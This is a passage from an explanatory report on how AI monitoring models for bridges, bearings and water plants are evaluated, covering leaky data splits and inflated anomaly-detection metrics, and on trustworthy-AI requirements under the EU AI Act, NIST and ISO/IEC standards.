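The number of different bearings in the training set strongly affected performance. Vieira and colleagues trained models on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type from the Ottawa data, adjusting the length of training so that every model processed the same number of samples. The average AUROC rose with the number of bearings, and the other three datasets showed the same trend. Models also did better on the Ottawa data than on the Paderborn data, although the Ottawa data contain only 60 recordings of 20 bearings and the Paderborn data contain 1,360 recordings of 17. Each Ottawa bearing appears in three states of health, which makes it harder for a model to predict the fault by recognizing the bearing.

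An owner collecting data should therefore prefer recording more machines to making more recordings of each one. But every bearing used for training is one fewer for testing, and a test on two or three bearings gives a very uncertain score.

Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. On the Case Western data with a split by bearing, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) using standard vibration measures reached 85.1%, compared with 74.5% for the neural network. The random forest also did better on the Hanoi data, but the neural network did better on the other two datasets. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have helped to make deep learning popular in this field, because larger models memorise more easily.

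A few studies of the Paderborn data apparently used strict splits by bearing and still reported strong results, including 98.3% accuracy in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, so it is unclear how well a model can do on unseen Paderborn bearings. This does not affect the comparison in the table, which uses the same model throughout.

### Matching the split to the use

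A split by bearing suits a model that must keep working after maintenance staff replace a bearing. An owner who plans to install the model on other machines needs a split by machine, which is a harder test. Many industrial records identify only the sensor, not the bearing. For these, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor, or preferably by groups of neighbouring sensors, because a sensor also picks up vibration from nearby bearings. No split removes every leak. If all the faulty recordings contain electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, a model can learn the interference.

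Sometimes the same asset should appear in both the training and test sets. Yan's detector for the KW51 bridge learns how that bridge normally vibrates and then monitors it, so normal data from KW51 belong in both sets. Such a test gives no evidence about other bridges. Information can also leak between the sets, to a lesser degree, if training and test records come from the same afternoon and share its weather and traffic. Splitting the data by date would prevent this.

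### How common leaky splits are

Vieira and colleagues summarise two earlier audits of the bearing literature. One found test designs susceptible to this bias in nearly all the studies it reviewed from 2008 to 2020, including 40 of the 41 that used the Case Western data. The other examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously.

The researchers added 18 papers published in 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, one did not explain its split, and none split it by bearing. All but one reported results of at least 97%, and five reported 100%. Leaky splits were still getting through peer review in 2025, but the sample cannot give a precise rate for the whole field because it is small and the researchers picked only ten of the papers at random, from one journal.

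The problem is harder to fix because the Case Western dataset is popular and has only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. If a test includes healthy data from a bearing used in training, information leaks from training into the test. Avoiding this means training on the healthy bearing at one end and testing on the healthy bearing at the other.

Test design can also inflate scores in intrusion detection. Lamberts and colleagues describe a study that used data from a miniature gas pipeline, on which 35 attacks were each run several times, sometimes with slight variations. The researchers shuffled all the network packets before splitting them into training and test sets, so the model had probably seen examples of every attack during training. Its score measures how well it recognises known attacks, but an operator also needs to know how it would handle a new one.

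### Point adjustment

Researchers who use the SWaT water treatment data usually avoid this leak by training on the normal days and testing on the days with attacks. Many of their scores are still inflated by a scoring step called point adjustment.

An attack on a water plant can last for thousands of readings. Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any one reading during an attack, the scorer marks every reading of that attack as detected, and then calculates precision, detection rate and F1. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which this step raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the alarms.

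There is a reasonable argument for this adjustment. Operators need only one alarm per event, because an alarm during an attack will lead them to check the plant and discover the rest. It hardly matters whether the detector also flags the next thousand readings, but without adjustment, a detector that raises one prompt alarm per attack and then stops scores close to zero.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) accepts this argument for the detection rate but points out that it does not apply to precision. After adjustment, one lucky alarm counts as hundreds or thousands of correct ones, while a false alarm still counts as one. In the paper's example, half the alerts are wrong, so precision should be 0.5, but adjustment raises it to almost 1. The 2018 paper that introduced the method used anomalies much shorter than those in some later datasets, so the distortion would have been much smaller.

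In 2022 Kim and colleagues showed that random anomaly scores could beat published detectors under point adjustment. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeated the test on SWaT and on WADI, the Singapore water distribution testbed with 127 sensors. The table gives some of their F1 scores with and without adjustment. GDN and Anomaly Transformer are deep learning models, and MERLIN is an older method that looks for unusual stretches of data. PCA (principal component analysis) is the linear method that Yan used on bridges. The magnitude rule uses the overall size of the sensor readings at each moment as the anomaly score.

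| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.560 | 0.335 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| Magnitude rule | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.353 | 0.281 |

Random guessing ranks first on both testbeds with adjustment, and PCA ranks first without it. PCA's lead over GDN on SWaT is too small to mean much, because PCA's own score varied from 0.756 to 0.833 depending on how the researchers rescaled the errors. A fair reading is that PCA does no worse than the deep models on SWaT. Its lead on WADI is larger.

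### Why random alarms score so well

Suppose a detector raises an alarm at random on a share q of all readings. It catches an anomaly that lasts L readings unless every one of those readings escapes an alarm. If all anomalies have the same length, then after adjustment:

adjusted detection rate = 1 − (1 − q)^L

Suppose a detector flags each reading at random with probability q = 1%, and each anomaly lasts L = 500 readings. The chance of missing an anomaly completely is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the adjusted detection rate is 99.3%. Attacks make up 12.2% of the SWaT test readings, so after adjustment, correctly flagged readings are 12.1% of the total (99.3% of 12.2%) and false alarms are 0.9% (1% of the 87.8% that are normal). Precision is therefore 12.1 / (12.1 + 0.9), or about 93%, and F1 is 0.96. Without adjustment, the same alarms have a detection rate of 1%, a precision of 12.2% and an F1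 of 0.02.

The inflation grows with the length of the anomalies. With the same random alarms, adjusted F1 would be 0.74 for anomalies of 100 readings and only 0.16 for anomalies of 10. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) counts 35 anomalous stretches in SWaT's test data, with an average length of 1,560 readings. The longest has 35,900, about ten hours at one reading a second, and the other 34 average about 550.

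Sarfraz and colleagues write that their random detector flags each reading with a probability of 0.5, but such a detector could not produce their adjusted F1 of 0.963. If it flagged half of all normal readings, its adjusted precision would be about 22% and its adjusted F1 would be 0.36. The higher score comes from their scoring rule, which calculates F1 at whichever threshold gives the best result on the test set. The detector evidently produces random scores, and the best threshold is strict for the adjusted F1 and very loose for the unadjusted F1. In their detailed results, the unadjusted version has a detection rate of 99.7% and a precision of 12.2%, so it raises an alarm almost all the time.

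The two scores of 0.963 and 0.218 therefore belong to two different sets of alarms. The effect of adjustment looks worse when the same alarms are scored both ways, because the worked example scores 0.96 with adjustment and 0.02 without it. MERLIN's unadjusted score on SWaT, which combines a detection rate of 100% with a precision of 12.2%, is no better than that of a detector that raises alarms constantly.

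Choosing the threshold that scores best on the test set is a form of leakage, since an operator has to set the threshold before the attacks happen. Sarfraz and colleagues say they were unhappy with this choice but made it to match the papers they were comparing. All the F1 scores in the table are therefore upper limits on what the same methods would achieve with a threshold fixed in advance.

### What SWaT and WADI scores measure

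SWaT is not a good test even without the adjustment. The magnitude rule uses no learned model, but its unadjusted F1 of 0.782 is higher than that of four of the six deep models that Sarfraz and colleagues ran. The rule and those four models all have detection rates of 63–65% and precisions of 94–99%. The longest attack supplies about two thirds of SWaT's attack readings, which suggests that all five detect that attack and little else, although the published averages cannot confirm this.

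Sarfraz and colleagues also trained simple linear models to imitate the deep ones. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, compared with 0.810 for the original, and the imitation of TranAD, another deep model, scored 0.800, compared with 0.799. Anything the deep models had learned that the linear models could not imitate made almost no difference to detecting the attacks in this dataset.

The labels are also a problem because an attack on a water plant may take a while to have a visible effect, and the plant may take a while to recover. Lamberts and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say when an attack in SWaT begins and ends. An alarm during the recovery can count as false even though an operator would want it.

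WADI scores are hard to compare because researchers use different sets of sensors. Some studies drop part of the 127 without saying which or why. On one common selection of 112 sensors, GDN's unadjusted F1 is 0.571, compared with 0.347 on the full set. A paper that compared the first figure with a rival's result on all 127 sensors would show a large improvement due to the sensor selection, not the model. Sarfraz and colleagues say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark altogether.

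Results on other datasets could compensate for these flaws, but 509 of the 609 papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used a single dataset. Two thirds used only private data, which other researchers cannot check. SWaT or the gas pipeline data appeared in a fifth of all the papers, and in most of those that used public data. The review covers papers up to 2021, so current practice may be better.

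### Crediting one alarm per event

Other metrics can keep the idea behind point adjustment without its flaw. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite F1, which combines the share of events detected with the precision of the unadjusted alarms. Segment-wise F1, an older alternative, counts each anomaly with at least one alarm as a hit and each unbroken run of alarms that touches no anomaly as one false alarm.

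A small made-up test shows how these metrics behave. The data contain 90,000 normal readings and 25 anomalies of 500 readings each, so anomalies make up roughly the same share of readings as attacks do in SWaT. A useful detector catches 20 of the 25 anomalies, with an alarm lasting 50 readings each time, and raises ten false alarms of ten readings each. The test compares it with the random detector from the worked example and with a detector whose alarm is always on.

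| Metric | Useful detector | Random alarms (1%) | Always on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Segment-wise F1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Composite F1 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only composite F1 ranks the useful detector first. Ordinary F1 ranks it below the detector that is always on, so the defenders of point adjustment were right that ordinary F1 needed fixing. *DQE* (2026) similarly argues that, under most existing metrics, a detector that covers much of one anomaly can score higher than one that briefly flags all of them. Segment-wise F1 fails because a continuous alarm overlaps every anomaly and so never counts as false.

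Kim and colleagues proposed a different repair, PA%K, which credits the whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at zero, it is ordinary point adjustment, as *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains. At K = 20, the random detector gets almost no credit, but neither does the useful one, which flags only 10% of each anomaly, so its score drops back to 0.15. Whether this is fair depends on the fault. An operator who gets a short alarm will see an overflowing tank at once, but might look for a slow leak, find nothing and dismiss the alarm.

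Another version gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings after an anomaly starts. This is sensible where late alarms are useless, but lucky guesses can still earn credit. With a limit of 50 readings in the made-up test, random alarms on 5% of all readings would score about 0.81, because at least one is likely to fall within those 50 readings.

Composite F1 gives an alarm in the last second of an attack the same credit as one in the first. Its precision still counts individual readings, so one hour-long false alarm lowers the score more than fifty one-minute ones, though the fifty would annoy an operator far more. The score also changes with the base rate, like any measure that includes precision. An owner would learn more from the number of events caught, the number of separate false alarms per day and the typical detection delay, reported separately. A single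 score is mainly useful to researchers who need to rank many detectors.

### What researchers use now

Point adjustment is much less respected than it was, but it is still used. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that random predictions can still score fairly highly under it. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes the metrics in TSB-AD, a recent benchmark suite that retains the adjusted F1 "for completeness" alongside several newer metrics, including composite F1 under the name event-based F1.

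The suite's recommended main metric is VUS-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over several widths of a tolerance zone around each anomaly. The tolerance zone gives near misses partial credit. VUS-PR needs no threshold, so researchers cannot raise the score by tuning one on the test set. Like AUROC, it doesn't show how the detector will perform at the threshold the control room uses.

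Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors can still beat the newer metrics. The main test used 250 single-sensor recordings with one anomaly each. Lyu counted the recordings on which random scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. By this standard, the newer metrics work when the random detector gets a single run. Random scores reached the threshold on 11% of recordings for affiliation F1, which measures how close in time alarms are to anomalies, and on 5% or fewer for every other newer metric.

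Reporting only the best of 41 random attempts raised the share to 98% for affiliation F1 and to at least 60% for metrics based on the ROC curve. The share was 8% for VUS-PR and between 7% and 14% for PA%K. When there is only one anomaly to find, a random detector's ROC area varies widely around 0.5, so some attempts score very well. Its precision stays close to the base rate, typically 0.3% in these recordings, however many attempts the researcher makes. Lyu recommends metrics based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report a single run or state how many runs they made. The study did not include SWaT, WADI or composite F1.

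Researchers can easily pick the best of many attempts without noticing. Boggia and colleagues compared transformer models, a type of neural network, on ten datasets including SWaT and WADI. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. For one family of models, they searched for the window length, step size and model size that scored highest on each dataset. They ran two rival models, USAD and TranAD, with the settings from their original papers. On SWaT, the best tuned model scored 0.964, USAD 0.838 and TranAD 0.000, although TranAD had been among the better deep models in tests by Sarfraz and colleagues. SWaT's training period contains no attacks, so the search must have used labels from the attack period. Some of the tuned model's lead may therefore come from the search rather than the model.

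## The requirements for trustworthy AI and their legal force

A suitable metric and a strict split make an accuracy figure easier to believe, but they do not show an owner what the model will do when a sensor fails, or who must act on its alarms. Since 2019, governments and standards bodies have published lists of properties an AI system should have before people rely on it, usually under the name "trustworthy AI". Most lists are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which will make many of the properties compulsory for some infrastructure monitoring models from December 2027.

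### The EU, NIST and ISO/IEC lists

The European list comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
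- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control the quality of all data.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain outputs, and know the system's limits.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
- Societal and environmental wellbeing.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, and outsiders can audit the system.

Accuracy is only one part of the second requirement.

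The guidelines end with an assessment list for developers and for organisations that use AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2019) reported plans to pilot it that summer and review it in early 2020. The expert group published the final version, ALTAI, in July 2020. It is a self-assessment, so the developer both answers the questions and judges the answers. The accuracy questions include whether low accuracy could have critical or damaging consequences and whether the developer monitors and documents accuracy, but a developer can answer yes to both even if the model performs poorly.

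NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others. It asks developers to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and to describe the test method. Most of the bearing studies that Vieira and colleagues reviewed would not meet that request.

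The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have no single list of this kind. Their terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify. Separate documents cover the parts:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors can certify an organisation against it.
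- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines quality characteristics for AI systems, including robustness and transparency.
- ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers measuring the performance of classifiers.
- ISO/IEC 24029, in several parts, covers the robustness of neural networks.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a machine.

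A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a vendor runs its business. Buyers can easily misread it as evidence that the vendor's leak detector finds leaks.

The EU and NIST lists agree on most of the content but group it differently. Both include accuracy, robustness, safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The EU list puts the first four under one heading, while NIST divides them among three and separates explainability from transparency. Human oversight is a separate requirement in the EU list but not one of NIST's seven characteristics, although NIST covers it elsewhere in its framework. Only the EU list has a heading for society and the environment. No heading in either list mentions detection delay or the number of alarms an operator can handle, both of which matter a great deal in a control room.

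### Where privacy and fairness matter

Both lists apply to any kind of AI, including systems that screen job applicants, so some items matter less for a monitoring model. An accelerometer on a bridge deck records no personal data, and a model that detects faulty pump bearings makes no judgments about people that could infringe their rights. For a vibration model, a sentence explaining why privacy does not apply is probably enough.

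Camera images of railway track or a bridge deck can include passers-by and number plates, so the owner has to decide how long to keep the images and whether to blur them first. Household water meters can reveal when people are at home, which a pressure sensor on a water main does not. An optical fibre that records sound along a street poses a privacy risk between these two, since it may pick up footsteps and traffic.

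Fairness matters when a model influences which places get inspected or repaired first. A water company may have more sensors in newer districts, or may have trained its model on leaks that residents reported, which would favour districts where people complain more. Leaks elsewhere would then run longer. An overall detection rate does not show this, so the company needs a separate rate for each district.

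Even with separate rates, what counts as fair is not obvious. Suppose the detector from the earlier worked example serves two districts, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% in both. Leaks affect 1% of time windows in the old district and 0.1% in the new one, so 49% of alarms are real in the old district but only 9% in the new one. A manager who wants crews to waste the same share of their visits in each district would need a stricter threshold in the new one, where more leaks would then go undetected. Equal detection and equal precision conflict whenever the base rates differ, unless the detector is perfect.

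It is harder to compare a model's performance between districts when each has only a few leaks. Suppose a model finds nine of ten leaks in one district and six of ten in another. A model that works equally well in both and finds 15 of the 20 leaks would show a gap at least this large by chance about 30% of the time.

### From requirements to tests

Engineers can't test for "robustness" or "accountability" directly, so each requirement has to become a measurable property with a test that leaves a record. The table gives one workable translation for infrastructure monitoring. The last column shows whether engineers have an accepted way to measure the property, not whether they agree on a pass mark.

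| Requirement | Measurable property | Test | Evidence | Accepted measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Detection rate by fault size, false alarms per day, detection delay | Trial on assets and faults kept out of training, plus a long run on normal operation | Counts of hits, misses and false alarms, with the data split | Yes |
| Robustness and safety | Loss of performance when sensors fail or conditions change | Deliberately corrupted or missing inputs; separate results by season and load | Test report stating the operating range | Partly |
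| Security | Detection rate when an attacker manipulates the data | Simulated attacks with a stated level of access | List of attacks tried and their results | Partly |
| Human oversight | Share of alarms that operators handle correctly, and time taken | Control-room exercise mixing real and false alarms | Exercise log | **No** |
| Explainability | Explanation fidelity, and whether explanations improve decisions | Change the inputs an explanation names and check the output; compare operators with and without explanations | Results of both comparisons | **No** |
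| Transparency | Share of alarms traceable to their data, model version and threshold | Audit of a random sample of alarms | Logs and version records | Partly |
| Privacy | Amount of identifiable personal data collected and kept | Search of stored images for recognisable people and number plates | Data inventory and search results | Partly |
| Fairness | Detection rate and repair delay by district | Comparison between districts, with confidence intervals | Table of results by district | **No** |
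| Accountability | Share of alarms and past incidents with a named person responsible | Trace several incidents from alarm to decision | Incident records | **No** |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Energy used; water or service lost through misses and false alarms | Metering, and a review of incidents | Annual figures | **No** |

The accepted measures of accuracy are those inspection engineers already use, such as the probability-of-detection curve. There are many measures of robustness and security, but their results depend on which disturbances or attacks the tester chooses. A proposed reporting template, the Industrial AI Robustness Card, would at least make those choices visible. Human oversight and accountability depend as much on the organisation using the model as on the model itself, so a vendor cannot document them alone.

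A model can do well on most rows of the table and still be useless for detecting faults. Yan's detector at the Vänersborg bridge collects no personal data, runs on a small computer, and gives a score that an engineer can trace to particular vibration frequencies, but it flagged only 2.3% of the faulty minutes. A minimum standard for detection is therefore still needed alongside the table, and the lists include no weights for trading one row off against another.

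### Which monitoring models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets rules according to risk and reserves its main technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists among these systems AI safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger life and health. The duties fall mostly on the provider, which is usually the vendor, but a utility that builds a detector and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

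The Act can classify a monitoring model as high-risk by two routes. The first is Annex III, which lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III does not list railways or oil pipelines, so it does not cover a model that monitors either of Yan's railway bridges.

The second route is product law, under which a model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale. For some products, including rail systems, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to the law for that sector. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments signed in July, moved machinery into this group. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August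 2028. These requirements could affect a model that stops a turbine to protect people nearby, but probably not one that only schedules bearing replacements.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its provider intends it to protect people or property from harm, or if its failure puts them in danger. Systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or performance, do not qualify. The European Parliament and Council added an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

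The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, advises on how to apply these terms. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out three conditions for the infrastructure category. The model must be a safety component, serve one of the listed sectors, and be used by a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same leak detector could therefore be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one. Operators do not have to tell vendors that they have been designated, and can instead ask for a compliant system in their procurement documents.

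The table shows how the Commission classified some monitoring systems in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that accompanies the draft.

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Model that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | If it failed, people could be on the bridge when it collapsed |
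| Grid anomaly detector supporting decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Grid anomaly detector whose findings an operator checks | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Model that warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several |
| Predictive maintenance of road infrastructure | No | One precaution among several |
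| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines | No | Other safety systems work independently |
| Cybersecurity monitor for grid networks | No | Serves cybersecurity only |

These examples are hard to reconcile. The two grid anomaly detectors do nearly the same job, and a person makes the decision in both cases. Yet the European Commission also states in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, except as evidence that its task is narrow or preparatory.

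The bridge example raises a similar problem. The Commission calls that model an additional safety component, like an emergency button, even though the bridge can be managed without it. But for predictive maintenance, the Commission gives the infrastructure's ability to work without the model as a reason to exclude it. The approach in the bridge example fits the Act better, because recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function.

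The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also considers only false alarms. It notes that a wrong warning does not cause an outage, but a failure to warn is usually more dangerous, especially if operators have come to rely on the model and no longer check for themselves.

A crack monitor on a road bridge may or may not count as a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the draft's safety functions include detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if nobody acted on them. That describes crack monitoring well, but so does "predictive maintenance". The most sensible test is whether something else would catch the fault in time. If inspectors still visit every year and the crack grows slowly, the monitor is a supplement. If the owner cancels the visits because of the monitor, a missed crack can lead to a collapse, and the monitor looks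 like a safety component under the second part of the definition. Cancelling inspections could therefore bring an unchanged model within the law's scope.

The legal status of attack detectors for water plants is also uncertain. The system in the Commission's cybersecurity example monitors network traffic and works separately from the equipment that controls the grid. A detector trained on SWaT-style data uses tank levels and flows, and would flag a broken valve as well as an attack, so it is harder to argue that it serves only cybersecurity.

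The Commission can still change the draft guidelines, which it published seven weeks before the presidents of the Parliament and Council signed the amended definition. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its text appears in the European Commission's *Article 15*, and the main duties are as follows:

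- The system must reach an "appropriate" level of all three properties and perform consistently throughout its life.
- The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, in itself and in its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this.
- If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.
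- The system must resist attempts to manipulate it, including through its training data and through inputs designed to fool it.

The fourth duty addresses a problem that arises when inspectors visit only the pipes that a model flags. Nobody discovers the leaks the model misses, so the leaking pipes go into the next training set as healthy, and the model learns to miss similar leaks with more confidence. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged pipes would break this feedback loop, at some cost.

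The fifth applies to any detector that learns what is normal from a plant's own data. An attacker who is already altering readings during the training period can teach the model that the altered readings are normal. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting those in this part of Article 15.

The provider chooses the accuracy metric. The vendor of the detector in the worked example could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.0%, even though fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms are real. A regulator might object that this level is not "appropriate", or that the instructions leave out something operators need, but Article 15 does not require a false alarm rate or a realistic base rate. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually close this gap.

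Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a water or grid model assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to check the model's accuracy figure before sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment body. The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must complete before using most other Annex III systems. A water company therefore has no duty under that provision to check whether its model serves some districts worse than others.

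### Standards and start dates

Providers can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards for high-risk AI are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

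In October 2026, the Commission announced the publication of the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. The other standards were still in development, so providers had no harmonised method for measuring accuracy or robustness under Article 15.

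Because the law contains so few numbers, the people who write these standards will make many of the practical decisions. Their process therefore deserves attention, but outsiders have found it hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

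The European Parliament and Council gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
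| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a detector before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A leak detector launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale years later with no declared accuracy. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which will matter for road bridges because many of them belong to public bodies.

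An owner buying a monitoring model in the next few years cannot assume that the AI Act has already ensured the model's quality, but can still ask for everything in Article 15 by contract.

### US and allied guidance

US guidance on AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary, although older sector rules are still binding. A pipeline operator must follow the leak detection rules whether or not its software uses machine learning.

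In April 2026 NIST began adapting its framework for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), describes the plan, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors the profile will serve. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and then explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

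In one of the note's examples, an AI system monitors a facility or plant. Sheh and Stanley want such a system to withstand inputs manipulated by an attacker, and they want someone to watch for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". Such a region is close to an operating range, the conditions for which someone has tested and approved the model. For example, a detector tested on a water plant at flows between 50% and 100% of capacity would need a separate check that warns operators when the flow drops to 30%, because nobody knows how reliable the detector's alarms are at that flow. This recommendation is more specific than anything in Article 15, and an engineer could test the check by feeding in data from outside the range and counting how often the warning appears.

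Sheh and Stanley also list needs that the general framework does not stress, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually and visibly instead of failing all at once). They mention old equipment and widely scattered assets as practical limits. NIST set up a group of interested organisations to comment on the work, but no draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December 2026.

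In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies, including those of the UK, Canada and Germany. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as the controllers that open valves. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place. They also prefer that operators send data out of the control network to the AI system rather than give the system standing access to the network.

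That advice suits monitoring models, which need to read data but rarely need to send commands. If an attacker takes over a detector that can only receive readings, the worst result is a false or missing alarm. An attacker with a route back into the control network might also be able to operate the pumps.

NIST is also drafting a cybersecurity profile for AI in general. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of its recommendations, including keeping tested backups of important AI assets and deciding in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy. For a monitoring model, that decision could cover when operators should stop relying on its alarms and go back to manual checks.

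### Requirements without thresholds

Critics object that these documents name desirable qualities without stating how much of each is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on both subjects. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of these three terms. NIST's framework deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept.

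Without thresholds, compliance can become paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* suggests yes-or-no compliance checks, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. These records are useful, but a vendor could answer yes to both questions for the Vänersborg detector if it had documented the 2.3% detection rate and recorded the tests, even if the results were poor.

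The usual reply is that a general law cannot set numerical limits, because the right limits depend on the sector. This is convincing up to a point. The false alarm rate allowed for fuel tank tests would be far too high for a model that makes a decision every minute. The crack size that a model must find depends on the steel and the load, and the acceptable delay depends on whether the fault is a slow leak or a burst main. Any single figure would be too lax for some assets and impossible to meet for others. Lawmakers seem to accept the argument, since the Omnibus moves machinery to its own sector's law and lets the Commission relax the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

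But the reply works only if someone in the sector sets the numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency has set them for fuel tanks, and nuclear inspectors work to a stated flaw size. US rules for hazardous liquid pipelines still set no minimum leak size, and neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework contains a detection rate for bridge monitors. The objection therefore holds for most assets for now, and the owner has to choose the thresholds.

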